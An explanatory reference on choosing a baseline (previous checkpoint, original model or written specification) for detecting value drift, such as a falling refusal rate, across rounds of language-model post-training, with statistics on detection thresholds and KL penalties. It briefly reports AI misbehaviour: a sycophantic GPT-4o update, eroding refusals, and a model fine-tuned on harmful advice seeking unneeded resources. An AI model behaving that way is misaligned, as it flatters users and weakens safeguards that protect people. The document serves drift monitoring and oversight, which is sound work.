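# Choosing the baseline for measuring value drift in iterative post-training

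## Rounds of post-training and the three possible baselines

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They then train it further to shape its behavior, such as how it answers questions, what tone it takes, and which requests it refuses. This later training is called post-training, and developers rarely do it just once. They train a model, use it to produce material for more training, and train again, saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at the end of each round.

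Each round of post-training changes the model, partly in ways the developer did not intend. Value drift is an unintended change in the values a model expresses in its answers or actions. For example, a model that refuses nearly every request for help with a crime might refuse somewhat fewer six months later, although nobody meant to make it more permissive. Detecting drift requires comparing the current checkpoint with a baseline. The obvious candidates are the previous checkpoint, the original model, and a written specification of how the model should behave. The same model can show a different amount of drift against each of them.

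### What happens in a round

M(0) is the model that enters the first round, and M(t) is the checkpoint at the end of round t. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) breaks a round into three steps. In round t, M(t−1) first writes multiple answers to each question in a fixed collection (50 per question in the paper's experiments). A scoring rule then sorts the answers, and the developer builds a training set from the result. Finally, the developer trains M(t−1) on that set to produce M(t).

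The last step comes in several forms. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and pushes the model towards the better one and away from the worse one. Reinforcement learning scores the model's answers as it produces them and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers combine these methods. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on its own best outputs, then reinforcement learning again.

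Wu and colleagues used maths, coding and general-knowledge questions with known solutions, so they could score each answer as right or wrong. Tone and values can't be scored this way. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an alternative. Meta ran six rounds of post-training. For each prompt, it typically drew 10 to 30 answers from its latest chat model, and a reward model trained on human preference judgments picked the best one. Meta fine-tuned on the chosen answers together with other data, then applied DPO using recent human comparisons. If the reward model has a bias, such as scoring flattering answers slightly too high, that bias can affect the training data in every round.

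Procedures also differ in which model each round starts from. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, round t continues from M(t−1), so the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) carry over. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a recent self-improvement method, does the same. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) instead fine-tunes the original model afresh each round, using data that the newest model generates.

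Rounds stay connected even when each one restarts. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tried both designs in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* and point out that when every cycle restarts, only the generated dataset passes information forward. But a dataset of a model's own answers is full of that model's habits, and the next model trains on them. So value drift needs measuring under either design, even if the two carry different risks.

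### From a value to a number

Researchers can't read a model's values directly from its answers, so they measure a proxy. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked a model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o rate each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's "value" on a topic is the average probability of each stance. Roe and colleagues had a model score answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed a trait. Both methods use a probe set (the questions), a judge (the model or person that scores the answers) and an average.

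This reference uses one example throughout, a probe set of 1,000 requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's email account. The judge labels each answer as a refusal or compliance. The refusal rate of checkpoint t, written v(t), is the percentage of these requests that the checkpoint refuses.

Refusals are among the easier things to judge. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared an AI judge's labels with reviewers' labels on 72 answers to harmful requests, and 71 matched. The judge doesn't have to be perfect. Kaplan argues that if it makes the same mistakes on both checkpoints, they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, unless the behaviour changes in ways the judge can't detect.

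That argument only works if the judge and the settings under which the model answers stay the same from round to round. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, then tested whether it would grab resources or access it didn't need. When the model could reason before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points below that of a version trained on correct advice, a difference indistinguishable from zero. With reasoning switched off, the same weights came out 30 points lower. An evaluator who changed that setting between rounds would measure a large shift even if the weights had not changed.

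Even with everything frozen, v(t) wobbles. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and the 1,000 requests are only a sample of all the requests someone could have written. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, comes with the warning that one model, tested twice, can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for this sampling noise. For a yes-or-no score over n independent questions, the standard error (the typical size of the wobble) is

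SE = √( v(1 − v) / n ).

With v = 0.90 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points. A comparison of two checkpoints contains the noise of both, so its standard error is √(0.95² + 0.95²), about 1.34 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 2.6 points. The running example uses 2.6 points as its detection threshold, treating a measured difference above it as a real change and anything smaller as noise.

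The threshold controls only the rate of false alarms. An unchanged model will still cross it about one time in twenty. Kaplan saw roughly this rate on the resource-grabbing questions, where two samples from the same model appeared to differ in 2 of 40 cases. A checkpoint whose true refusal rate has fallen by exactly 2.6 points will cross the threshold only about half the time. A change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.8 points here, to be detected 80% of the time. Kaplan's own set of harmful requests had only 35 questions, and the smallest changes it could detect 80% of the time ranged from 11 to 23 points.

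Halving the threshold takes four times as many questions. Putting the same questions to both checkpoints and subtracting the scores question by question lowers the threshold without adding questions, because part of the noise cancels. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores would lower the threshold from 2.6 points to about 1.9. Near-duplicate questions raise it. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. The running example ignores both corrections and keeps the threshold at 2.6 points.

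### Three baselines

With v(t) in hand, the three comparisons are three subtractions:

- **Per-round change:** v(t) − v(t−1), the current checkpoint against the one before it.
- **Cumulative drift:** v(t) − v(0), the current checkpoint against the anchor model, a fixed earlier model that the developer keeps for comparison. Here it is the model that entered the first round.
- **Gap to the specification:** v(t) − s, where s is the score that the specification calls for.

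Researchers have not agreed on which of the three baselines to use. Bhatia and colleagues define drift as the difference between any two checkpoints, which leaves the baseline open. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for models that improve themselves by rewriting their prompts, uses the initial model as the baseline so that swings from one cycle to the next can't hide a long-term trend. Roe and colleagues also use a fixed baseline, the model in which they first implanted a trait. They count a rise as amplification only if it reaches 15 points out of 100, to avoid counting noise in their judge's scores.

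To isolate the effect of harmful training data, Kaplan compared each model mainly with a twin that had received the same amount of training on correct advice. That is the right comparison for this purpose, but it doesn't show how far a model has moved from the original. In an exploratory comparison, training on correct advice alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and measuring against the twin leaves out that entire drop.

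The third baseline takes extra work because a prose specification has to be converted into a number, s. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this by having one model write test prompts for every statement in a developer's published guidelines and another model judge whether the answers complied. For OpenAI's guidelines, this produced 920 prompts from 46 statements. The conversion is simpler for the 1,000 requests. The specification requires the model to refuse all of them, so s should be 100%. But judges occasionally mislabel refusals, so suppose the developer sets s at 97%.

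Now take a model through three invented rounds:

| Checkpoint | Refusal rate | Against previous checkpoint | Against anchor model | Against target of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(0) | 90% | – | – | −7 |
| M(1) | 94% | +4 | +4 | −3 |
| M(2) | 95% | +1 | +5 | −2 |
| M(3) | 93% | −2 | +3 | −4 |

The assessment of M(3) depends on the baseline. M(3) scores 2 points lower than M(2), a drop smaller than the threshold, so the test detects no change. It scores 3 points higher than the anchor model, which is a real improvement. It falls 4 points short of the specification, and this shortfall is also clearly real, because a fixed target has no sampling noise of its own and the threshold for this comparison is only about 1.9 points. All three results are correct. The drop from M(2) to M(3) may be noise, or it may be the first of many losses that are each too small to detect in a single round.

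Published figures show something similar. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the company's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave. In order of release, GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore scored 2 points below GPT-5 Thinking, 15 points above GPT-4o, and 13 points short of full compliance. By Miller's formula, the threshold for two models near 88% on 596 independent prompts is about 3.7 points, so the 2-point drop could easily be chance. These models are separate product releases, not consecutive rounds of one training run, but the arithmetic is the same.

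### The reference model in training

Training often involves a comparison with an older model too, and it is easy to confuse that comparison with the baseline. In reinforcement learning on human preferences, the model earns a reward for good answers minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, writes the quantity to maximise as

reward − λ · KL(new model ‖ reference model).

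Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models distribute their probabilities. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from the new model, computes each answer's log probability under the new model and under the reference model, and averages the differences. The result is zero if the two models are identical. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. DPO's formula also includes a reference model.

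The reference model constrains training while it runs, and the baseline is used to judge the result afterwards. They need not be the same model. In the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues, the penalty held each new model near the checkpoint that began the current cycle, while the score measured change from the model that existed before the first cycle. This kind of penalty limits how much the model changes in each cycle but doesn't limit the total change over many cycles.

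A low KL value also cannot substitute for v(t), because KL is averaged over all the words of all the sampled answers, and most of those words have nothing to do with whether the model refuses. Roe and colleagues make the related point that a penalty applied to single tokens (words or pieces of words) may not prevent slow drift in higher-level behaviour.

Some of the newest recipes have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning and that the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, train without a reference model. These recipes instead limit the gap between the model in training and the copy of it that generated the practice answers. This keeps training stable but does not keep the model near M(0), so a developer who cares about that distance has to measure it separately.

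### Change that the developer wanted

Post-training is meant to change behaviour, so a large value of v(t) − v(0) isn't necessarily bad, and the number alone doesn't show whether the change was intended. In the early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data and rebalanced the examples to correct this. A probe set for apologetic tone could well have shown a steep fall from the first round to the last, as Meta intended. In April 2025, by contrast, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with its users. Ahmed and colleagues cite this as a change that went against OpenAI's own specification.

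The specification can also change. Guo and Wolfe expected part of the rise in compliance across OpenAI's models because the company had revised the Model Spec after training the older ones. GPT-4o therefore loses some marks for not following rules introduced after it was trained.

An intended change can also bring an unintended one. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on test problems rose over successive rounds while the models' solutions became less varied and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the average over seven behavioural dimensions stayed flat although two had clearly shifted. Whether a change was intended therefore has to be judged separately for each score. For the 1,000 requests, the developer wants the refusal rate as close to 97% as training can bring it and never wants it to fall, so any real fall counts as value drift,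 whatever else the round was supposed to achieve.

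## How small changes per round add up below a detection threshold

Suppose a model starts with a refusal rate of 90% and every round of post-training lowers it by 0.3 percentage points, so that the rate after t rounds is v(t) = 90 − 0.3t. Out of 1,000 requests that the model should refuse, it complies with three more each round. The developer tests every checkpoint on a separate sample of 1,000 such requests and compares the result with the previous checkpoint's. The steady loss is an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic, and training experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave this way.

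### Twenty rounds of 0.3 points

With a standard error of 1.34 points for the difference between two checkpoints, a true fall of 0.3 points is only 0.3 / 1.34 = 0.22 standard errors. The test raises an alarm when the measured difference lands more than 1.96 standard errors (2.63 points) from zero in either direction. With Z standing for a standard normal variable, the chances are:

- alarm for a fall: P(Z < −1.96 + 0.22) = P(Z < −1.74) = 4.1%
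- alarm for a rise: P(Z > 1.96 + 0.22) = P(Z > 2.18) = 1.5%

The total chance of an alarm is 5.6%, compared with 5.0% for a model that hasn't changed. About a quarter of the alarms wrongly indicate a rise in refusals.

Waiting for more rounds doesn't help much. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 20 rounds is about 68% for the drifting model and 64% for an unchanged one, so an alarm somewhere in the series is almost no evidence of drift. Correcting for repeated testing reduces false alarms but makes each per-round test even less likely to detect drift.

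Now compare M(20) with the anchor model. The refusal rate has fallen to 84%, and the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000 ) = 0.0150,

or 1.50 points. The loss of 6 points is four standard errors. The table gives the chance of an alarm from each test if the developer runs it once, at the round shown.

| Round | True refusal rate | Total loss | Per-round test | Test against anchor model |
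|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 0.3 points | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 88.5% | 1.5 points | 5.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 56% |
| 14 | 85.8% | 4.2 points | 5.4% | 82% |
| 20 | 84.0% | 6.0 points | 5.4% | 98% |

The anchor comparison first reaches 80% power at round 14. If the standard error stayed at 1.34 points, it would reach that power at round 13, when the loss passes 3.8 points. But yes-or-no scores get noisier as they move towards 50%, so the standard error and the threshold both grow slightly as the refusal rate falls. This also makes the per-round test slightly worse.

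A developer could try to make the per-round test more sensitive by using more requests. To detect a 0.3-point fall 80% of the time, the standard error has to shrink to 0.3 / 2.8 = 0.107 points, which takes about 2.8² × 2 × 0.09 / 0.003² ≈ 157,000 requests per checkpoint. At that precision, other sources of variation start to matter. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) reran unchanged models with a different batch size (the number of prompts the hardware processes together). Tiny numerical differences changed 0.3% to 1.0% of the refusal decisions on 720 unsafe prompts. Many such changes cancel in an average, but they are as common as the 0.3-point fall the developer is trying to detect.

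### Adding the differences back together

The information about the drift is still in the per-round measurements. Write out the changes over T rounds and add them:

[v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(T) − v(T−1)] = v(T) − v(0).

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (this is called a telescoping sum). The same happens with noisy data. If the measured rate is m(t) = v(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the error, then the measured differences add up to v(T) − v(0) + e(T) − e(0). Over 20 rounds, all nineteen intermediate errors cancel, which leaves exactly the same noise as a direct comparison with the anchor model.

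Adding up the per-round changes to find the total drift requires the developer to use the same measurement of M(7) when comparing it with M(6) and with M(8). The developer also needs to record each measured change, such as −0.9, +0.7 or −1.1, because the total can't be recovered from twenty entries of "no significant change".

Fitting a line to the full series can detect drift more reliably than comparing the two endpoints. If drift is steady, a straight line fitted through all 21 measurements has a slope of −0.3 points per round with a standard error of about 0.04. That slope is nearly eight standard errors from zero, compared with four for the difference between the endpoints. The fitted line would reach 80% power by round 10. This advantage depends on the drift being roughly linear, which the endpoint comparison doesn't assume.

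The summed change is much less precise if the developer draws fresh samples for every comparison, with 1,000 new requests for M(t−1) and another 1,000 for M(t). M(7), for example, is then measured twice, with two separate errors that don't cancel. The variances of the 20 independent differences add up, so the standard error of the sum is 1.34 × √20 = 6.0 points, or 6.7 once the growing noise is counted. A loss of 6 points is less than one standard error, and a test on the sum would detect it about 15% of the time. Reusing each model's measurement detects the same loss 98% of the time with just over half as many answers.

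Putting the same fresh requests to both models recovers some of the lost precision. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that inputs on which two models make the same decision add nothing to the difference in their scores, so all the signal and noise come from disagreements. Suppose that in one round 13 of 1,000 requests flip from refusal to compliance and 10 flip back. The net loss is 0.3 points, the disagreement rate is 2.3%, and the standard error is about √(0.023 / 1,000), or 0.48 points. That is much smaller than the 1.34 points without pairing, but the per-round test still raises an alarm only about 10% of the time. Over 20 rounds, the sum of the fresh paired differences has a standard error of 2.1 points.

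A direct paired comparison of M(0) and M(20) does better again. They comply with 10% and 16% of the requests, so they can disagree on at most 26% of them, which caps the standard error at 1.6 points. (This assumes that each model gives a fixed answer to each request. Balachandran's guarantees also leave out open-ended answers scored by a judge, although the variance arithmetic carries over to the judge's refusal labels.)

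The anchor's error is the easiest part to reduce, because the anchor model doesn't change. Kaplan runs the unmodified model in every test session as a control. In the running example, 20 sessions would measure M(0) on 20,000 requests and cut its standard error from 0.95 points to 0.21. The 6-point loss would then be about five standard errors instead of four. Running the control each time also shows whether the judge or the test settings have shifted.

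### Steady, random and reversing drift

The anchor comparison has the greatest advantage when drift is steady. If every round moves the refusal rate by d in the same direction, the total change after T rounds is Td. This could happen if the developer uses the same reward model in every round and it scores compliance slightly higher than refusal.

Suppose instead that each round moves the rate by 0.3 points up or down at random. The expected total change is zero, but the variances add, so the typical distance from the start after T rounds is 0.3 × √T. That is 1.3 points after 20 rounds, and it takes 400 rounds to reach 6 points. The anchor test would raise an alarm after round 20 only about 17% of the time, but there is usually much less drift to detect.

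Most real cases probably combine steady loss with random change. If a model steadily loses 0.1 points per round and also changes randomly by about 0.5 points per round, then after T rounds the steady loss totals 0.1T and the random changes typically add up to about 0.5√T. The two are equal at round 25. Before then, the scores seem to vary mostly at random, and a developer could reasonably conclude that there is no systematic drift.

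Drift can also reverse. If the refusal rate falls by 0.3 points in odd rounds and recovers in even ones, the net change after 20 rounds is zero. If it falls for ten rounds and recovers for ten, M(10) is 3 points below the anchor model and M(20) matches it. Comparing against the anchor only at round 20 would miss the drop and whatever M(10) did while people were using it. Lambert shows one reinforcement learning run on the open model OLMo-2-7B, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, in which the KL divergence from that model rose and then fluctuated over about a million practice answers. This is a single run, and KL isn't a refusal rate, but it suggests that steady drift in one direction is only one possibility.

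These patterns differ in net displacement, |v(T) − v(0)|, but cover the same total distance, which is the sum of |v(t) − v(t−1)| over all rounds. Twenty steps of 0.3 points always cover a distance of 6 points. The net displacement is 6 points for steady drift, typically about 1.3 points for random drift, and zero for drift that reverses completely.

Distance travelled is almost useless with noisy measurements, even though it counts reversals that net change would miss. Taking absolute values makes every error positive, so errors add up instead of cancelling. An unchanged model would show an average absolute difference of 1.07 points per round, or 21 points of apparent travel over 20 rounds. The steadily drifting model would show about 24, and most of the difference comes from the extra noise at lower refusal rates.

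Changes can cancel out across requests as well as across rounds. Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions and then checked its answers to non-medical ones. Accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by only 1.1 points, but 9.9% of the answers had changed, and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong. Similarly, a refusal rate could stay at 90% while the model starts refusing one kind of request and stops refusing another.

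### Distances between whole models

A refusal rate summarises one behaviour. To ask how far the whole model has moved, researchers compare the probabilities that two models assign to every possible answer. Total variation is the simplest such distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all answers y. It equals the largest difference in probability that the two models assign to any set of answers. "All refusals" is one such set, so the refusal rate on a prompt can't change by more than the total variation on that prompt.

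Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from M(0) to M(2) is at most the distance from M(0) to M(1) plus the distance from M(1) to M(2). After T rounds that each change the model by e, the total distance is therefore at most Te. Steady drift in one direction reaches this limit until the distance hits its maximum of 1, while drift that wanders or reverses stays below it.

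The same is true of the share of prompts on which two models make different decisions. If M(0) and M(T) differ on a prompt, at least one pair of adjacent checkpoints must differ on it too. Usama and Qadir use this to bound drift over a series of updates. Before each update, the developer declares which inputs it should affect, and any decision that changes on other inputs counts as leakage. The leakage relative to the original model is then at most the sum of the leakages at each step. With 5% leakage allowed per update, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules out any amount of leakage.

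The sum can also greatly overstate the drift. Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty that discouraged changes to decisions outside each update's declared scope. Adding the certified limits for each step gave upper bounds on these unintended changes of 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama. Certifying the drift directly against the original model gave bounds of 5.2% and 6.8%, and the measured drift was 4.3% and 5.8%. The summed bounds are looser partly because steps can overlap or undo each other, and partly because each certified limit includes its own allowance for sampling error. A developer who has kept the original model can therefore get a much tighter bound than one who has only the per-step results. Without the penalty, the same four updates changed 19.0% and 41.1% of the decisions outside their declared scopes.

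KL divergence, the quantity that training penalties usually limit, does not obey the triangle inequality. Take two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with standard deviation 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean μ. The logarithm of the ratio of their heights at a point x is μx − μ²/2. Under the shifted curve, x averages μ, so

KL = μ² − μ²/2 = μ²/2.

If each round shifts the mean of a unit-variance normal distribution by d in the same direction, the KL divergence between consecutive rounds is d²/2, and over T rounds these divergences add up to Td²/2. But the mean has moved by Td in total, so the KL divergence between the last distribution and the first is T²d²/2, which is T times the sum. With d = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the divergence is 0.005 per round and the sum is 0.1, while the divergence from the start is 2.0.

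Moving a Gaussian's mean twice in the same direction, by equal small steps, produces four times the KL divergence of a single step, which is close to the most that two such steps can produce. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* that two small steps with divergences ε₁ and ε₂ can produce a total of at most about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), or 4ε when both equal ε. With larger steps, changes in the distribution's spread can make the total larger still.

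Language models aren't Gaussian, but the refusal example shows nearly the same growth. The KL between an 89.7% and a 90% refusal rate is about 0.00005. The KLs of all 20 steps sum to 0.0008, but the KL between 84% and 90% is 0.017, about 21 times that sum. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) explains, for right and wrong answers, that the KL between two models is at least the KL between their yes-or-no outcome rates, so these small figures are minimums for the whole model. In Usama and Qadir's multiple-choice tests, models with an average KL of 0.01 to 0.03 from the original had changed between 1.4% and 5.2% of their decisions. A flat-looking KL chart therefore doesn't rule out a 6-point drop in refusals.

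Per-round KL limits can be turned into a valid limit on the total change by converting them to total variation, which can be added across rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of κ implies a total variation of at most √(κ/2). *MMLA* (2026), which proposes an architecture for models that keep learning, uses this to prove that the total variation from the original is at most the sum of √(κ/2) over all updates. In the Gaussian example, this bound is 20 × √0.0025 = 1.0, the largest possible total variation, while the true value is 0.68. The theorem also applies to only one fixed input history at a time. *MMLA* points out that a KL limit on the training prompts doesn't automatically cover other prompts. Even a small change can also be harmful.

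### Resetting the training reference

The growth of KL matters in practice because many developers penalise it, and some periodically replace the model they measure it from. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Several papers call the reference model an "anchor" even when it is replaced, so their anchors may not be the fixed anchor model used for measurement here.

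Lambert gives the formula for the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model scores compliance slightly too high, by just enough to move the optimum from a 90% refusal rate to 89.7%. In log-odds, ln(v / (1 − v)), that is a fall from 2.197 to 2.164, or 0.033.

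If M(0) stays the reference, the optimum in every later round is still 89.7%. Real training may take several rounds to get there, but the objective offers nothing for going further. If the developer makes the latest checkpoint the reference after each round, every round subtracts another 0.033. After 20 rounds the log-odds are 1.539, which is a refusal rate of 82.3%. In general, T rounds with the same reward and a reset after each one have the same optimum as a single round with the penalty divided by T. (This calculation assumes that each round reaches its optimum and that every request starts with a 90% chance of refusal.)

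A cap on KL has the same weakness. Lambert describes how the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models chose a target KL and adjusted λ automatically to reach it. Such a target limits the total distance only if the reference stays fixed. If the reference is reset each round, every round gets a new allowance, and 20 steps in a straight line can go 400 times as far in KL terms as one step. The KL chart also restarts at zero after every reset, because the model and its reference are then identical, so after the first reset it no longer measures distance from M(0).

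Developers have good reasons to reset the reference model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They found that the KL term could come to dominate training and shrink the updates, so when validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent snapshot and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates. Validation scores kept improving after a reset, but when they extended the first run without one, its score on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of clearing the optimiser. The validation set covered maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following, so it had little chance of revealing a change in values.

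*ADPO* (2025) compared the two kinds of reference more directly, in small preference-learning experiments. One version froze the reference for all 80 passes through the data, and the other replaced it every five passes. The moving reference did better in three of four noisy scenarios, by 5% to 11%. The paper recommends moving references for exploration and fixed ones for learning from a stable teacher. The experiments measured task performance, which replacing the reference should improve.

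*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes Anchored Learning, a method that moves its reference in a more controlled way. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the new task and freezes it. Training then returns to the original model and proceeds in stages, each of which trains the model to imitate a blend of the current model and the frozen copy. If the blend averages probabilities and gives the copy weight α, the KL from the current model to the blend is at most α times the KL from the current model to the copy, which limits the step at each stage.

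Even when each step is limited, the changes add up. If the model matches each blend exactly, the share of the original model left after t stages is (1 − α)^t. With α = 0.5 and five stages, the default settings Wang and colleagues used, about 3% is left. The frozen copy determines where the model is heading, and the limit on each step only determines how fast the model approaches it. The process at least has an end point, unlike repeated resets under a biased reward.

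The experiments of Wang and colleagues give a good reason not to dismiss per-step limits altogether. On a school-maths task, their method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 18% to 94%, while its average on general tests fell from 57% to 53%. Ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate reached 93% on the task, but the general average fell to 50%. Smaller, better-controlled steps can evidently produce a better final model. But the theory covers only the training inputs, and the model still did worse on general tests than the original, a loss that only a comparison with the original could reveal.

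Removing the penalty entirely removes even the per-round limit. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied training that rewards only correct final answers. They measured drift as KL from a fixed distribution of human language, and proved that a series of checkpoints can get steadily better at the task while the drift of their written reasoning grows without bound. The proof shows that this is possible under such a reward, but gives little indication of how far a typical run drifts. They also proved that any fixed cap on drift from that distribution lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

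Some methods keep a fixed reference. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) penalises KL divergence from a fixed base model. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026), which studies image generators, combines a moving reference to stabilise updates with a frozen one to retain the original behaviour. A developer can also penalise drift in a single behaviour. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) trains a model to show a behaviour equally often under different prompts, with an optional reward term that pulls the target rate back to its value before training. The paper's experiments omitted this term because the target rate had little room to drift in the sycophancy test. Applied to refusals, such a term would directly penalise the distance from 90%, however many times the developer had reset the KL reference.

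## What each baseline can and cannot show

A developer who keeps every checkpoint can run all three comparisons. The results will sometimes conflict, as they did for M(3) in the first example, and someone then has to decide which result should delay a release. That decision depends on what each comparison can show and what it misses.

### The previous checkpoint

Comparing M(t) with M(t−1) is mainly useful for finding causes, because the two models differ by only one round of training. If the refusal rate falls by 5 points between M(6) and M(7), the cause lies in round 7's data, scoring rule or training settings. If the developer finds the same drop between M(0) and M(7), they have seven rounds to search.

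The comparison also offers a simple remedy in going back one version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company rolled back an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

Consecutive checkpoints also usually have similar abilities, which makes their behaviour easier to compare. If one model can complete long software tasks and the other can't, for example, their behaviour on those tasks is hard to compare.

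But when the loss is only 0.3 points per round, the per-round test hardly ever raises an alarm for the right reason. By round 20, rolling back to M(19) recovers only 0.3 of the 6 points lost, because M(19) itself refuses just 84.3% of the requests.

Comparing each round only with the one before also hides losses that the developer knows about. Suppose round 6 makes the model much better at coding but lowers its refusal rate by 4 points, and the developer accepts the trade. The round 7 comparison starts from the lower rate, so it doesn't show the loss. Unless someone recorded those 4 points, the next such trade will appear to be the first.

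Carefully recorded per-round changes add up to the total drift, but a developer who adds them up is in effect using the anchor model as the baseline instead of the previous round's model.

### The anchor model

Comparing with M(0) measures the net change directly, even if the intermediate records are missing. It is less useful for locating the cause, but stored checkpoints make up much of the difference. If M(20) scores 8 points below M(0) and the whole drop happened in one round, the developer can find that round in about five tests by checking M(10), then M(5) or M(15), and continuing to halve the range. This search doesn't help if the loss came in 20 equal steps, because no single round caused it.

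A harder problem is that the anchor comparison also picks up changes the developer wanted. In the version of its Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues tested, OpenAI asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology. In September 2025, it changed the recommended style to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. If the anchor model was trained under the old rule and the probe set scores the length of refusals, every later model that follows the new rule will show a large change and set off the alarm.

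The developer could replace the anchor after each approved change. If this happens often enough, the anchor becomes the previous checkpoint, with all of that baseline's problems. A more careful approach is to replace the anchor only for the behaviour that was meant to change, here the style of refusals, and keep M(0) for everything else.

The anchor may also have been wrong from the start. A model that keeps M(0)'s 90% refusal rate for 20 rounds shows no drift, but it still complies with 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests. An evaluator who had chosen the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as the anchor would have counted any later correction as drift.

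Old models can be too weak for new tasks. The same September 2025 revision added principles for models that act as agents, such as staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects. A model that can't operate a computer will get a perfect score on a test of whether it deletes a company's files, but only because it is unable to delete them. For such tasks the developer needs a later anchor, probably the first checkpoint that could do them reliably. Outside evaluators also have to deal with companies retiring old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it left developers' access unchanged at that point.

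Comparing each model with the anchor can also miss the loss of an earlier gain. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 90% to 96% over the first ten rounds, then falls by 0.3 points a round for the next twenty, returning to 90%. The anchor comparison shows a gain or no change throughout, and the per-round test probably misses the decline too. Yet M(30) complies with 100 of the 1,000 requests, up from 40 for M(10).

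Comparing with the best earlier checkpoint closes this gap. Anthropic did something similar when it compared Claude Opus 4.8 with both its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best-aligned model. But when scores are noisy, the best score is probably partly luck. If 20 checkpoints are all equally good, the highest measured rate will typically be about 1.8 points above the true rate. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh requests before using it as a baseline.

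### The specification

Both of those baselines compare one model with another, so they don't show whether either model behaves well. A specification provides a standard for judging that. M(0) is 7 points below the 97% target before the first round begins.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and protecting a business, and collected answers from twelve models. In one scenario, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Comparing these models with one another would have shown no difference, but all five failed to meet the Model Spec, which asks models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

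Zhang and colleagues see this as a tension within the document, which also calls for factual accuracy. It is debatable whether OpenAI should change the models or the text, but the question arose only from the comparison with the specification.

Outsiders can also use a published specification to see what the developer intended. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and accepts that the model's behaviour might not always match it.

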